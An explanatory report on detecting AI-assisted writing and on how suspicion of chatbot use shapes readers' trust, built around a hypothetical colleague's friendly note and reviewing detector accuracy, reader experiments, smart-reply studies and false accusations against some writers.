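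Detectors perform much better at the task they were built for, which is telling human writing from AI-generated writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, compared 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with versions that four AI models generated to match. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human passages in each of the six genres and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from each model in each genre.

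Jabarian and Imas also tested 160 human passages of under 50 words, about the length of Ruth's note, and AI versions of each. Pangram still flagged no more than 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, no more than 3.3%. But GPTZero missed between 7% and 20% of the AI restaurant reviews, depending on the model, and a third detector, OriginalityAI, gave no score for some passages because they were too short. All of the AI passages were fully generated, so the results don't show how often a detector would catch a short rewrite. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a cautious cut-off would avoid flagging text corrected with tools such as Grammarly, which would help a teacher who permits them. For Owen, it means that a clean result would not rule out AI help.

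Detectors make some errors more often with certain writers, such as people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. People had written every essay, but 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. AI assistance made the detectors more likely to classify the essays as human-written. A colleague writing carefully in a second language could therefore look more suspicious than Ruth.

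### Measuring how much AI changed

Newer programs estimate how much AI has edited a text instead of labelling it human or AI. Thai and colleagues trained one such program, EditLens, on human texts and their AI-edited versions to estimate how much the two differ in meaning and wording. Once trained, it needs only the edited text. It was right about 94% of the time when separating purely human texts from those that AI had edited or generated, compared with 81% for Pangram, the best older detector tested. It performed only slightly worse on Enron emails, a kind of text it was not trained on. Several of the EditLens researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells detectors, but Shan and colleagues also found that EditLens separated edited from human text much better than their own style measures did.

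EditLens also ranks kinds of help in a sensible order. When Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's standard instructions to 197 human-written texts, "Fix any mistakes" received the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" received the highest.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, go further and estimate which words AI changed. They describe the overall amount of editing as a product:

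*S* = *Q* × *M*

*Q* is the share of words that AI changed or added, and *M* is the average size of those changes, from 0 to 1. An added word counts as 1, and a replacement counts for less the closer it is in meaning to the word it replaced.

Ruth could work out these values for her own note by comparing it with her draft. At most eight of the note's 41 words survive from the draft in the same order ("the", "figures", "Tuesday", "I", "have", "send", "them", "today"), so *Q* is about 0.8. The draft had only five other words that the chatbot could have replaced, so most of the new words are additions, and *S* is at least 0.68. The grammar tool that turned "I cant cover for you again" into an offer to do so changed only one word in six, so *S* is at most 0.17, even though the meaning reversed. Measuring how much AI changed therefore doesn't show how much the change matters.

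Without the draft, the program must estimate all of this from the finished text. MixDetect ranks a random edited word as more suspicious than a random unedited one 88.5% of the time. Light correction barely changes its scores, as with EditLens. Bao and colleagues found that asking for heavier polishing mainly increased the share of words affected, while the size of each change stayed about the same.

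### What one short message can tell its reader

Schnell separates three tasks that people tend to treat as one: judging whether a text looks more human or more machine-like, working out how it was produced, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. Owen can attempt the first from the note alone, but the other two depend on how Ruth produced it, which the wording may not show.

Statistics sets a limit on how well anyone can do. If human and AI-assisted messages are equally common, no reader or program can be right more often than

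½ × (1 + *d*)

where *d*, the total variation distance, measures how differently people and chatbots write. It is 0 if both produce every possible message equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same message. Longer texts usually push *d* up, because small differences accumulate. For short, polite notes it is probably low, since people have always sent each other sentences like "hope your week is going well". If *d* were 0.2, even a perfect judge would be right only 60% of the time.

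Unlike the participants in these experiments, who judged texts by strangers, Owen can compare the friendly note with Ruth's earlier messages. But even if it is out of character, AI may not be the reason. Someone may have complained about her manner, or she may be in a good mood. And if she has used a chatbot since the day they met, he has no unaided messages to compare it with. Even in live chats, where people have a whole conversation to go on, their beliefs about whether a partner is using smart replies match actual use only weakly.

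Owen's impression of the note should therefore change his mind only a little. Suppose he thinks beforehand that Ruth uses a chatbot for three in ten of her messages, and he is about as perceptive as the LinkedIn readers, who suspected 43% of rewritten messages and 33% of untouched ones. If the note strikes him as AI-written, the probability that it is rises from 30% to about 36%. If it strikes him as entirely human, the probability falls to about 27%. For a reader as accurate as Russell and colleagues' frequent users were with full articles, the probability could rise from 30% to 91%, but a 41-word rewrite gives such a reader far less evidence. Owen would learn much more from finding out that Ruth runs most of her emails through a chatbot than from the note's wording.

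## What recipients assume when nobody mentions AI

Asking how far the note's wording should shift Owen's suspicion assumes that he is already suspicious, and he may not be. He opens Ruth's email between two others, sees no mention of chatbots, and assumes she wrote it. Zhu and Molnar ran two experiments on what readers assume in this situation, the first in November 2024 and the second seven months later. Both used fully AI-generated messages, not AI rewrites.

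### One email, four accounts of its origin

For the first experiment, Zhu and Molnar recruited 647 American adults for an online survey about social perceptions and did not mention AI. Each participant imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. In one scenario, Alex was a close friend with a broken leg, writing to thank the participant for a month of meals and errands. In the others, Alex was a stranger applying to be the family's nanny, a stranger applying for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a proposal. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, each about 230 words long, and Zhu and Molnar edited them lightly.

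Four groups of participants then received different information about how Alex had produced the email. One group read that Alex had written every word alone, another that a chatbot had generated the whole message and Alex had changed nothing, and a third that either might be true. The fourth group was told nothing, much like people reading ordinary email, and went straight to the questions.

Everyone rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and intelligence. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings within each scenario and averaged them, so a score of 0 is a typical impression and a positive score is a better one. The table also gives Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 counts as large.

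| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex | Gap from the "wrote it alone" group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 | – |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 higher, within chance |

Participants who knew that a chatbot had written Alex's email thought much less of Alex. Those told nothing about the chatbot thought as well of Alex as those who believed Alex had written the email, although a chatbot had written all of it. Their impressions were also clearly better than those of the uncertain group (*d* = 0.51).

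### The odds readers seem to give

Zhu and Molnar used the uncertain group to estimate how likely readers think AI use is. They assumed that readers who don't know where a message came from form a weighted average of the two impressions they would form if they did know:

*U* = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

*U* is the impression under uncertainty, *A* the impression when AI use is certain, *H* the impression when human writing is certain, and *p* the probability the reader gives to AI. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *U* = *H* + *p* × (*A* − *H*). Subtracting *H* from both sides and dividing by (*A* − *H*) leaves

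*p* = (*U* − *H*) / (*A* − *H*)

and the averages in the table then give

*p* = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) = −0.26 / −1.33 ≈ 0.195

Zhu and Molnar, who had the unrounded averages, report 19.4%. Even readers who had just heard that a chatbot might have written the email treated Alex as about four times as likely as the chatbot to have written it. The figure ranged from 14.3% for the data analyst's cover letter to 23.8% for the nanny's application, but with about 40 people in each combination of scenario and group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

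The same formula gives −3%, effectively zero, for the group that was told nothing. Even at the end of the 95% confidence interval that implies the most suspicion, their impression of Alex would be 0.08 below that of the "wrote it alone" group, and the formula would give only 6%.

Zhu and Molnar compare these results with participants' own habits. In the previous two weeks, 45.7% had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to somebody else, so Zhu and Molnar conclude that even the uncertain group was too generous to Alex. The comparison is loose because the 45.7% counts people, including anyone who had a chatbot tidy one email, while the 19% is the chance that a chatbot wrote the whole of one particular message. Participants had used chatbots for messages on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, and presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. So 19% could even be too high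 as an estimate for all messages. It is probably too low for long, careful emails like Alex's, because people are most likely to want help with those.

The result for readers who learned nothing is more secure, because no plausible rate of AI use is close to zero.

The 19% may reflect how willing readers are to suspect a sender, rather than how likely they think AI use is. Zhu and Molnar point out that treating a sincere friend as a fraud can damage the friendship, while taking a generated message for a sincere one is merely naive. If Owen thought there was a 40% chance that Ruth had used a chatbot, he might still give her the benefit of the doubt, and the formula would then give a figure well below 40%. Readers may also prefer to think that people don't send them machine-made thanks.

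### How common people think AI help is

Participants also estimated how many other people use chatbots to write or edit messages. On average, they guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever done so, but 45.7% of the participants had done so in the past two weeks alone. They guessed that 31.6% did so at least weekly, while 37.9% of the participants had done so on at least two of the past 14 days. Some of this underestimate may come from the sample, because people who take online surveys may use chatbots more than the general public.

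Participants guessed lower for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues, estimating that 34.0% had ever used a chatbot for messages and 24.8% did so weekly. People tend to resemble their friends, so this gap is harder to explain by the makeup of the sample. It fits the idea that people would rather not believe that those close to them use chatbots for messages.

An older study points the other way. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes surveys led by Zoe Purcell in which people saw examples of AI help with text, audio and video. In the second survey, 765 American adults rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. Purcell's team collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and did not specify who "others" were.

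The results are compatible if people's answers depend on whom they picture. They readily believe that people in general use AI, less readily that their friends do, and hardly think of it when reading a particular message. Owen might say in a survey that half his company uses chatbots for email and still assume that Ruth wrote her note herself.

### Texts, a dating profile and heavy users

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new American participants and less formal messages, because readers might have become warier as chatbots spread. The messages included a social media post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). Readers who learned nothing about a message's origin again judged the sender as favourably as readers who believed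 a person had written it.

This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew that a chatbot had written it gave lower ratings on all three. The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy together statistically accounted for the whole drop in their opinion of the sender. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the message assumed as much mental effort as readers who believed a person had written it, so they credited senders of generated apologies with effort the senders had not made.

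People who often use AI themselves were no more suspicious. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised the sender slightly less when they knew about the AI in the message. When they did not know about it, their impressions were essentially the same as those of people who never used AI. Molnar told Dolan this was the most surprising result, because Zhu and Molnar had expected experience with the tools to make people sceptical.

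It is also surprising because frequent AI users who judged articles for Russell and colleagues could nearly always tell whether AI had written them. But those readers knew to look for AI, and nothing in a text about a cancelled dinner prompts anyone to look.

### Why the possibility doesn't come to mind

Zhu and Molnar attribute their results to attention, and suggest that readers judge a sender by whatever they have in mind while reading. Thinking about AI use would change readers' judgement, but they don't think about it unless something raises it. Molnar and other colleagues had earlier studied a similar effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people's judgements of others' behaviour depended on how much attention they paid to the others' vaccination status.

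The main evidence comes from comparing readers who were told nothing about the email's source with readers who were told it was uncertain. Neither group knew how Alex had written the email, but the second group judged Alex more harshly. If the first group had already considered that Alex might have used AI and decided to be charitable, telling readers that the source was uncertain should have made little difference.

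Besides the reminder, though, the uncertain group read a paragraph before rating Alex that explained that chatbots can write all kinds of messages and that the results can be indistinguishable from human writing. Some participants may not have known that. Learning it can't be the whole explanation, since 72% of the participants had used a chatbot for some purpose in the past two weeks, and their familiarity with the tools was not significantly related to their impressions. Participants may also have taken the mention of AI as a hint that it ought to matter.

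Hypothetical scenarios have another problem. A survey that asks people to imagine an email "from Alex" more or less tells them that Alex wrote it, and participants tend to accept that along with the rest of the scenario. They have no earlier emails from Alex to compare it with and lose nothing by being wrong. Owen knows how Ruth usually writes and has to keep working with her, so he has more reason to wonder whether she wrote a message herself and more evidence to judge by.

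Zhu and Molnar's participants also read a single message, all lived in the United States, and judged text written entirely by a chatbot. The LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues tested real rewrites instead. Before anything in the study mentioned AI, participants rated each post's author on qualities such as honesty, knowledge of the topic and consideration for readers. The researchers had predicted that rewritten posts would seem more trustworthy because they are clearer, but they detected no difference between rewritten posts and originals.

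The attention account predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove it, because no group in the experiment was certain that a person had written the posts. If LinkedIn readers already slightly suspect that any post on the site is AI-written, they would mark down originals and rewrites alike, and the ratings would still match.

One result does suggest that readers took the rewritten posts at face value. The instruction that raised ratings most also told the software to add an idea that was not in the author's post. Readers rated the results as more trustworthy and more transparent, although the author had not checked the new material. Ruth's chatbot made a similar, smaller addition when it wrote that she knew how busy things had been, and Owen has little reason to discount that line if he thinks it came from her.

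### What makes readers wonder

People sometimes suspect AI without a researcher prompting them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* covers 863 one- to three-star reviews that Amazon displayed for 78 bestsellers in early 2026, and 4.4% of them suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, which ranged from computer security to gardening.

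Books about ChatGPT bring ChatGPT to mind, but they may also be more likely to contain its writing. All 13 suspicious reviews in that category concerned three titles, and the two that drew most of them were self-published. Two other accusations can't have been right, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Their reviewers disliked the writing and blamed a current technology. All the suspicious reviewers were unhappy customers, which suggests that disappointment also helps make readers suspect AI, and that a reader pleased with a friendly email has less reason to suspect it.

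Writing that doesn't suit its setting can have the same effect. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman et al., 2026) compared the signs of AI that 74 school and university students in Vermont described with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for marking text as AI-generated. The students mostly thought of AI writing as neutral, unemotional and without opinions, while the editors complained of an enthusiastic or promotional tone. The two groups expected different things of a writer, because students want a friend to sound as though they care and an encyclopedia is supposed to sound impartial.

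Many of the students' complaints were about text that was "overly friendly" or had more careful grammar than a text message needs. By that standard, Ruth's note is most likely to raise suspicion if it stands out from the messages Owen usually gets. He would pass over the line hoping his week is going well if everyone in the office writes that way, but he might stop at it if he and Ruth normally exchange four-word messages. Morgenstern and colleagues don't say whether the students' judgements were correct.

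Live conversation gives readers more cues. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its human counsellors, who worked without AI. They used a language model to search for signs that clients suspected AI and found 1,157 cases, or 1.5%.

In 231 of these conversations the counsellor had not directly answered a question. Replies were repetitive in 188, impersonal in 161 and slow in 110. More than two thirds of the suspicious clients raised the matter in the first half of the conversation. Some may have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many chats, although the helpline labelled them as such. Clients were also asking whether a person was there at all, which is a different worry from whether a person had help with the wording.

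Most counsellors addressed their clients' doubts. Of the 975 who offered reassurance, 534 had clients who became less suspicious and 269 had clients who moved on to other things. When counsellors returned to the client's problem without addressing the doubt, 95 of 182 clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. Someone sending an email can't settle a doubt as quickly, since Owen is unlikely to write back and ask.

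The 1.5% is consistent with Zhu and Molnar's zero. If 1.5% of their uninformed readers had silently concluded that a chatbot wrote the email, and had judged Alex as harshly as the readers who knew, the uninformed readers' average would have fallen by only 0.02, far too little for the experiment to detect. Experiments of this size can show that suspicion is rare among readers of ordinary messages, but not that it is absent.

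### Whether suspicion is growing

The share of helpline conversations in which clients suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The counsellors were human throughout, so greater AI use by the helpline doesn't explain the rise, though Shah and colleagues can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI. The model could count only the clients who showed their doubts, so the true share is probably higher.

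Morgenstern and colleagues collected all 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors used to mark pages as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors placed 2,717 of them in the first 14 months, or about 190 a month, and 9,165 in the last ten, or more than 900 a month. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, but the practice was also spreading, with 128 editors placing tags in June 2026 and 163 in September. The amount of AI text on Wikipedia may have grown over the same period, and the editors had an organised project to remove it, so the increase shows how a community behaves once it has decided to look for AI text.

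Schools and universities began judging early whether writing came from AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. More than 90% of the Vermont students believed they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but they answered during workshops, several of which were about AI. Molnar told Dolan that academics may be living in a bubble, since they have to police AI use and may start to see it in wholly human work, while people elsewhere seldom think about it. That contrast prompted the experiments.

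Accusations of AI use may also rise more than suspicion does. Hindi (2026) writes in *Does a typo prove you're human?* that "Did AI write that?" has become an online insult. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students an exchange about ending relationships by going silent, in which one person gives a careful opinion and the other replies, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the reply dismissed the opinion rather than commenting on who wrote it.

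Molnar now wants to find out what makes everyday readers alert to AI use. One possibility is high stakes, such as grades or hiring. The first experiment gives this little support, because the cover letter produced the lowest implied probability of AI use of the four emails, but nobody's job depended on the participants' answers. Another possibility is a bad personal experience, such as learning that a heartfelt message came from a chatbot. If that is what matters, Owen could trust his inbox for years until he makes one such discovery.

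## What suspicion does to trust

Suppose a colleague mentions to Owen that Ruth runs everything through ChatGPT. When he rereads her note, "hope your week is going well!" sounds different, though he still doesn't know whether she had help with this message. Experiments since 2019 suggest that he will probably think less of her anyway, and that how much less depends partly on how he thinks everyone else writes.

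### Airbnb hosts and the replicant effect

The first demonstration used Airbnb profiles. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine booking a stay and to rate hosts from profiles of 37 to 58 words. Real hosts had written every profile, so AI could affect the ratings only through participants' beliefs about it. Participants scored each host from 0 to 100 on how much they expected the host to keep a clean home, care about guests' needs and not cheat anyone. The average of the three scores was the host's trust rating.

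In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten host profiles. One group believed that the hosts had written them. The other group watched a short video of an invented AI system that turned a host's Facebook page into a profile, and saw a reminder of the system on every profile. Both groups gave the hosts an average trust rating of 66.64, so believing that AI had written every profile did not lower their ratings.

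For the second experiment, the researchers told just under 200 new participants that AI had written some of the ten profiles and hosts had written the rest, without saying which. Participants also marked each profile from 1 ("definitely human-written") to 6 ("definitely AI-generated"). This time, suspicion of AI went with lower trust, especially for the five profiles that had earned high trust in earlier research. For these, each extra point of suspicion went with a trust rating about 2.5 points lower, so readers who were sure of AI rated the host about 12.5 points below readers who were sure of a human. For the five profiles that had earned low trust, the difference between those two groups of readers was about 4 points.

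Participants in that experiment chose their own level of suspicion, so some may have called a profile AI-written because they already disliked the host. The third experiment largely avoids this problem. In a preliminary test, 80 people rated how AI-like 100 profiles seemed, and the researchers kept the 15 most AI-like and the 15 most human-like, all of average trustworthiness. Then 208 new participants each rated five of both kinds. One group believed that hosts had written everything. Three groups heard that the set was mixed, and of these one saw no labels, one saw the AI-like profiles labelled as generated, and one had to mark each profile for AI before rating the host. The researchers' regression gives these average trust ratings:

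| What participants believed | AI-like profiles | Human-like profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all of them | 71.1 | 69.3 | +1.8 |
| Mixed set, no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | −1.3 |
| Mixed set, labelled | 68.7 | 71.3 | −2.5 |
| Mixed set, marked for AI first | 66.2 | 69.4 | −3.2 |

People who thought hosts had written every profile trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more than the others. People who expected a mix of host-written and AI-written profiles trusted them less. Both groups saw the same profiles and were assigned at random, so a prior dislike of the profiles can't explain the difference.

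In the mixed groups, the AI-like profiles scored 3 to 5 points out of 100 lower, relative to the human-like ones, than in the first group. The smallest difference, in the group without labels, was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two regression models. The experiment made people only mildly suspicious. Those who rated the profiles for AI use gave the AI-like ones an average of 3.6 out of 6 and the human-like ones 2.8, so most were far from sure. A reader who is nearly certain that AI was used may react more strongly.

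Jakesch, French and colleagues used the term replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, for distrust that appears only when readers think they are seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Uncertainty about which profiles are AI-written doesn't seem to cause the distrust, which remained when the profiles were labelled. The researchers suggest that the mix makes readers notice the source. If every profile comes from the same system, readers can't use the source to tell hosts apart, so they judge by the content. In a mixed set, the source is one of the few differences between hosts, and readers of short texts tend to draw strong conclusions from small cues.

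Another reason comes from signalling theory. Readers can interpret a host's use of AI as a choice when other hosts write their own profiles, but not when the site writes everyone's. One participant called AI-written profiles handy but a bit lazy, and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

Joos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Navajas Fernández and colleagues that found a similar pattern in video. AI-altered video reduced trust most when people also saw unaltered video. Zhu and Molnar's readers also thought less of Alex when told only that a chatbot might have written the email. Owen's inbox is mixed as long as some of his colleagues write their own messages, and he is comparing Ruth with them.

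### Partners who did or didn't use smart replies

People who work together reply to each other, unlike Airbnb guests reading a stranger's profile. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied live conversations between 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the site to deal with unfairly rejected work, a problem many of them had experienced. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and averaged 21 messages.

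Each person was randomly assigned, independently of their partner, to a chat app with or without smart replies generated by Google's software. Neither partner knew whether the other had them. About 14% of all messages were smart replies, and people who could use them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

The researchers wanted to know how using smart replies changes a partner's opinion. They could not simply compare heavy users with light users, because people who tap many suggestions may differ in other ways, such as being less interested in the conversation. Comparing people who had access with people who didn't would be fair, but it would measure the effect of having the suggestions, including for those who ignored them. So the researchers combined the two comparisons, with a method that economists call instrumental variables. Leaving aside some adjustments, it is a division:

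effect of use = (average rating of people with access − average rating of people without) ÷ (share of smart replies sent by people with access − share sent by people without)

Suppose Ruth's app offered smart replies and Owen rated her afterwards. If access to smart replies changed his opinion only through the ones she sent, then dividing the effect of access on ratings like his by its effect on use gives the effect of the replies themselves.

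That "if" is the method's main assumption. It is plausible here because Owen couldn't see whether Ruth had access, so access alone could not have influenced him. It would fail if merely seeing the suggestions changed what Ruth typed herself. The researchers checked one way this could happen and found that people with access did not type significantly more positive messages of their own.

On this estimate, using more smart replies made people's partners rate them as more cooperative and feel more affiliation, or closeness, towards them. For ten extra percentage points of smart replies, the estimated gains are about 1.6 points for cooperation and 2.2 for affiliation on the study's scales. The coefficients themselves are 15.7 and 21.8, but they describe a change from no smart replies to only smart replies, which nobody in the analysis came close to.

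After the conversation, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them, from "never" to "always". The answers correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22), which accounted for about 5% of the variation in what people believed. Participants gave a partner worse ratings the more they thought that partner had used smart replies, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use.

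| Partner's opinion | When the person really used more smart replies | When the partner believed so |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Higher | Lower |
| Affiliation | Higher | Lower |
| Dominance | No detectable change | Higher |
| Kind of evidence | Random access | Correlation |

Ruth's friendly note may therefore help her with Owen as long as he believes she wrote it, but it may count against her once he doubts that.

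Two 2026 studies suggest that readers' beliefs about AI involvement affect how they judge edited text. *LLM or Human?* reports that readers of research abstracts could not reliably identify AI-written ones, yet their beliefs about AI involvement shaped their evaluations. They rated abstracts that AI had edited above those written entirely by people or entirely by AI. In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, 64% of participants said afterwards that they had judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. These participants tended to trust the rewritten posts less than the originals, while those who denied judging this way trusted the rewrites slightly more. The correlation was weak (−0.18), and participants answered after a task that had asked them to spot AI, which may have changed how they remembered their reasoning.

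### Where the friendliness came from

The gain from smart replies may come from their tone, since commercial systems tend to suggest cheerful answers. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues tested how suggestions affect tone in a second experiment with 291 pairs. Depending on the group, both partners saw Google's suggestions, only positive ones such as "I like it", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or none. This time the app told people who saw suggestions that they came from AI. A program scored the emotional tone of each conversation from −1 to 1.

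Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones (a standardised difference, *d*, of 0.35) or with Google's (0.32). Google's suggestions produced about the same tone as the deliberately positive ones, but not a significantly more positive tone than no suggestions. The differences between groups nearly vanished when the researchers scored only what people had typed themselves, so the suggestions changed the conversation because people sent them, and seeing them had little effect on the rest of what people wrote.

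That result is hard to reconcile with a finding from the first experiment, where people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves. The second experiment shows little sign that positivity spreads between partners in this way. It doesn't rule this out, though, because it was designed to compare kinds of suggestion, not to measure how one partner's use affects the other.

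The second experiment also didn't measure what partners thought of each other, so it is unclear whether positive wording is why smart-reply users were more likeable. If it is, a rewrite could help Ruth in the same way, but probably less reliably. A smart reply such as "Sounds good!" seldom contains anything its sender wouldn't say, whereas Ruth's rewrite tells Owen that she knows how busy he has been.

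### Whether coldness or suspicion comes first

Partners gave lower ratings to people they suspected of using smart replies. The suspicion may have made partners like them less. Or these people may have been curt or distracted, and partners who already disliked them may have attributed their manner to software. Either explanation would produce the same correlation. Adjusting for actual smart-reply use doesn't show which is right, because a person can be cold without using smart replies.

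Some evidence fits the second explanation. Shah and colleagues studied crisis counsellors who worked without AI, and found that clients who suspected it had often received impersonal or repetitive replies. Clients also connected AI with coldness. Of the 1,157 who raised the question, 226 described AI as lacking empathy, 250 said they didn't want it, and two preferred it. But the researchers looked for triggers only in conversations where clients voiced suspicion, so counsellors may have given impersonal replies just as often to clients who never suspected AI.

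*Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports a similar pattern on Amazon, where critical reviews that blamed AI complained much more than other critical reviews about shallow content (*d* = 0.90) and poor presentation (*d* = 0.78). Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing. Those reviewers probably formed their low opinion of the book before they blamed AI.

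The Airbnb experiment with labels supports the first explanation because the researchers controlled what participants believed about the set, and trust fell. Zhu and Molnar also chose at random which readers to tell about AI, and trust fell there too. Suspicion can therefore lower trust by itself, but nobody has established how much of the drop in the smart-reply conversations it explains.

An experiment could test both whether suspicion lowers trust and whether coldness causes suspicion. Trained actors would chat with participants without any AI, following a warm script with some and a cold script with others. Before participants rated their partners, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that their partner had used smart replies for about a third of the messages. If this half gave lower ratings than the other half after the same script, suspicion would be lowering trust.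 The other half would also say whether they suspected smart replies. If they suspected the cold actors more often than the warm ones, coldness would be causing suspicion.

Both effects could easily be real, and then each would strengthen the other. Owen finds one of Ruth's messages stiff, wonders whether she used a chatbot, and so reads her next message less generously. This can happen even if her actual use of chatbots never changes.

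### Who gets wrongly suspected

If suspicion depends on something other than actual AI use, it will sometimes fall on people who wrote every word themselves, and it may fall on some groups more than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) use the term "perceptual harm" for unequal treatment of social groups that results from seeming to use AI, whether or not they used it. They tested for it in three experiments with 940 Americans, who each judged four invented freelance writers by a photo, a name and a press release of 300 to 400 words.

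People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them by hand to make readers suspect AI. They added wordy sentences and swapped common words for rarer ones, changing "Meet friendly villagers" to "Encounter affable villagers", for example. Participants then said whether they thought AI had written each text, how good it was, and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

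| Comparison | Share judged to be AI-written | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Significant, but only the edited texts showed the gap |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | Within chance |
| Men with East Asian names and white American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Significant alone, but not once the analysis included writing style |

Kadoma and colleagues predicted that readers would suspect men more than women, because people associate men with enthusiasm for technology. They suggest that participants may have stereotyped the writers with East Asian names as technically skilled, or assumed that these writers needed help with English. They did not test either explanation, and the differences in the table are too modest to say much about any one group.

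The harm from suspicion was much clearer. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' likelihood of hiring a writer fell from around 75 when they were sure a person had written the text to around 40 when they were sure AI had. The size of the fall did not detectably differ by the writer's gender, race or apparent nationality, so any unfairness between groups came from differences in who was suspected.

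Participants suspected about seven more men than women in every hundred. By a rough calculation, the average man would lose only about 2.5 points from this unfairness, even if each extra suspicion led to the full 35-point drop. But nearly all of that loss would fall on a few men, and it could decide whether they got the job.

The 35-point fall is partly a correlation, so again suspicion may not have caused all of it. Participants who found a press release dull may have judged it AI-written for that reason, and would not have hired the writer anyway. In two of the experiments, the edited texts also got lower quality ratings than the untouched ones at the same level of suspicion, so the quality of the writing sometimes contributed to the fall. The researchers also asked directly about AI, which made participants more alert to it than most employers would be.

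Writers are unlikely to avoid suspicion by guessing what readers look for. Kadoma and colleagues found that some participants took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took them as a sign of a person. The researchers expect some writers to change their style to avoid seeming artificial, or to keep a record of their work to prove it is their own.

Autistic writers may also face more accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes a university professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor attributed this to being autistic and said such accusations were common among autistic people. In the study, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to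 300 words to remove differences in length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

These differences are small, and the detector is far out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm who was autistic, or that nobody had used AI for the newer posts. The study tested software rather than human readers, so the professor's experience is more relevant to Ruth and Owen, though it is one case. Chambers and Kelley also cite the 2023 survey of American teenagers, in which twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported being falsely accused over schoolwork. Kadoma and colleagues found no racial gap, but teachers judging pupils they know may act on different stereotypes from people judging strangers' press releases.

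### Accusations between people who know each other

Research on accusations between colleagues, friends and partners is newer, and most of it relies on people's own accounts. In *AI Could Have Written This*, Sarkar (2025) uses "AI shaming" to mean judging people badly over AI use, including by comparing their work with a machine's. He calls the comparison a classist slur in knowledge work. Such an accusation can hurt whether or not the accuser believes it.

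Colleagues have practical reasons to be wary. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers reported receiving "workslop", meaning careless AI-generated work, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. These figures rest on what recipients believed, so they may include some poor work that people produced without AI.

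Colleagues can also check their suspicions against other evidence. Choudhuri et al. interviewed and surveyed Microsoft employees and found that people judged a human colleague by how that person approached problems, took criticism and treated others over time. Owen, for example, knows whether Ruth has covered for him when he was ill. An Airbnb guest has only 50 words by which to judge a host, so doubt about the writing probably reduces the guest's trust in the host more than it would reduce Owen's trust in Ruth.

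Between romantic partners, the wording may matter more. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in relationships, 26 of them accounts by recipients. One recipient noticed that a partner's long, emotional messages had begun to sound the same. Another discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. Wang and Luppi write that such a discovery can make a couple's whole message history seem inauthentic. If so, it also damages trust in the messages the partner did write, because the recipient can no longer tell which ones they are.

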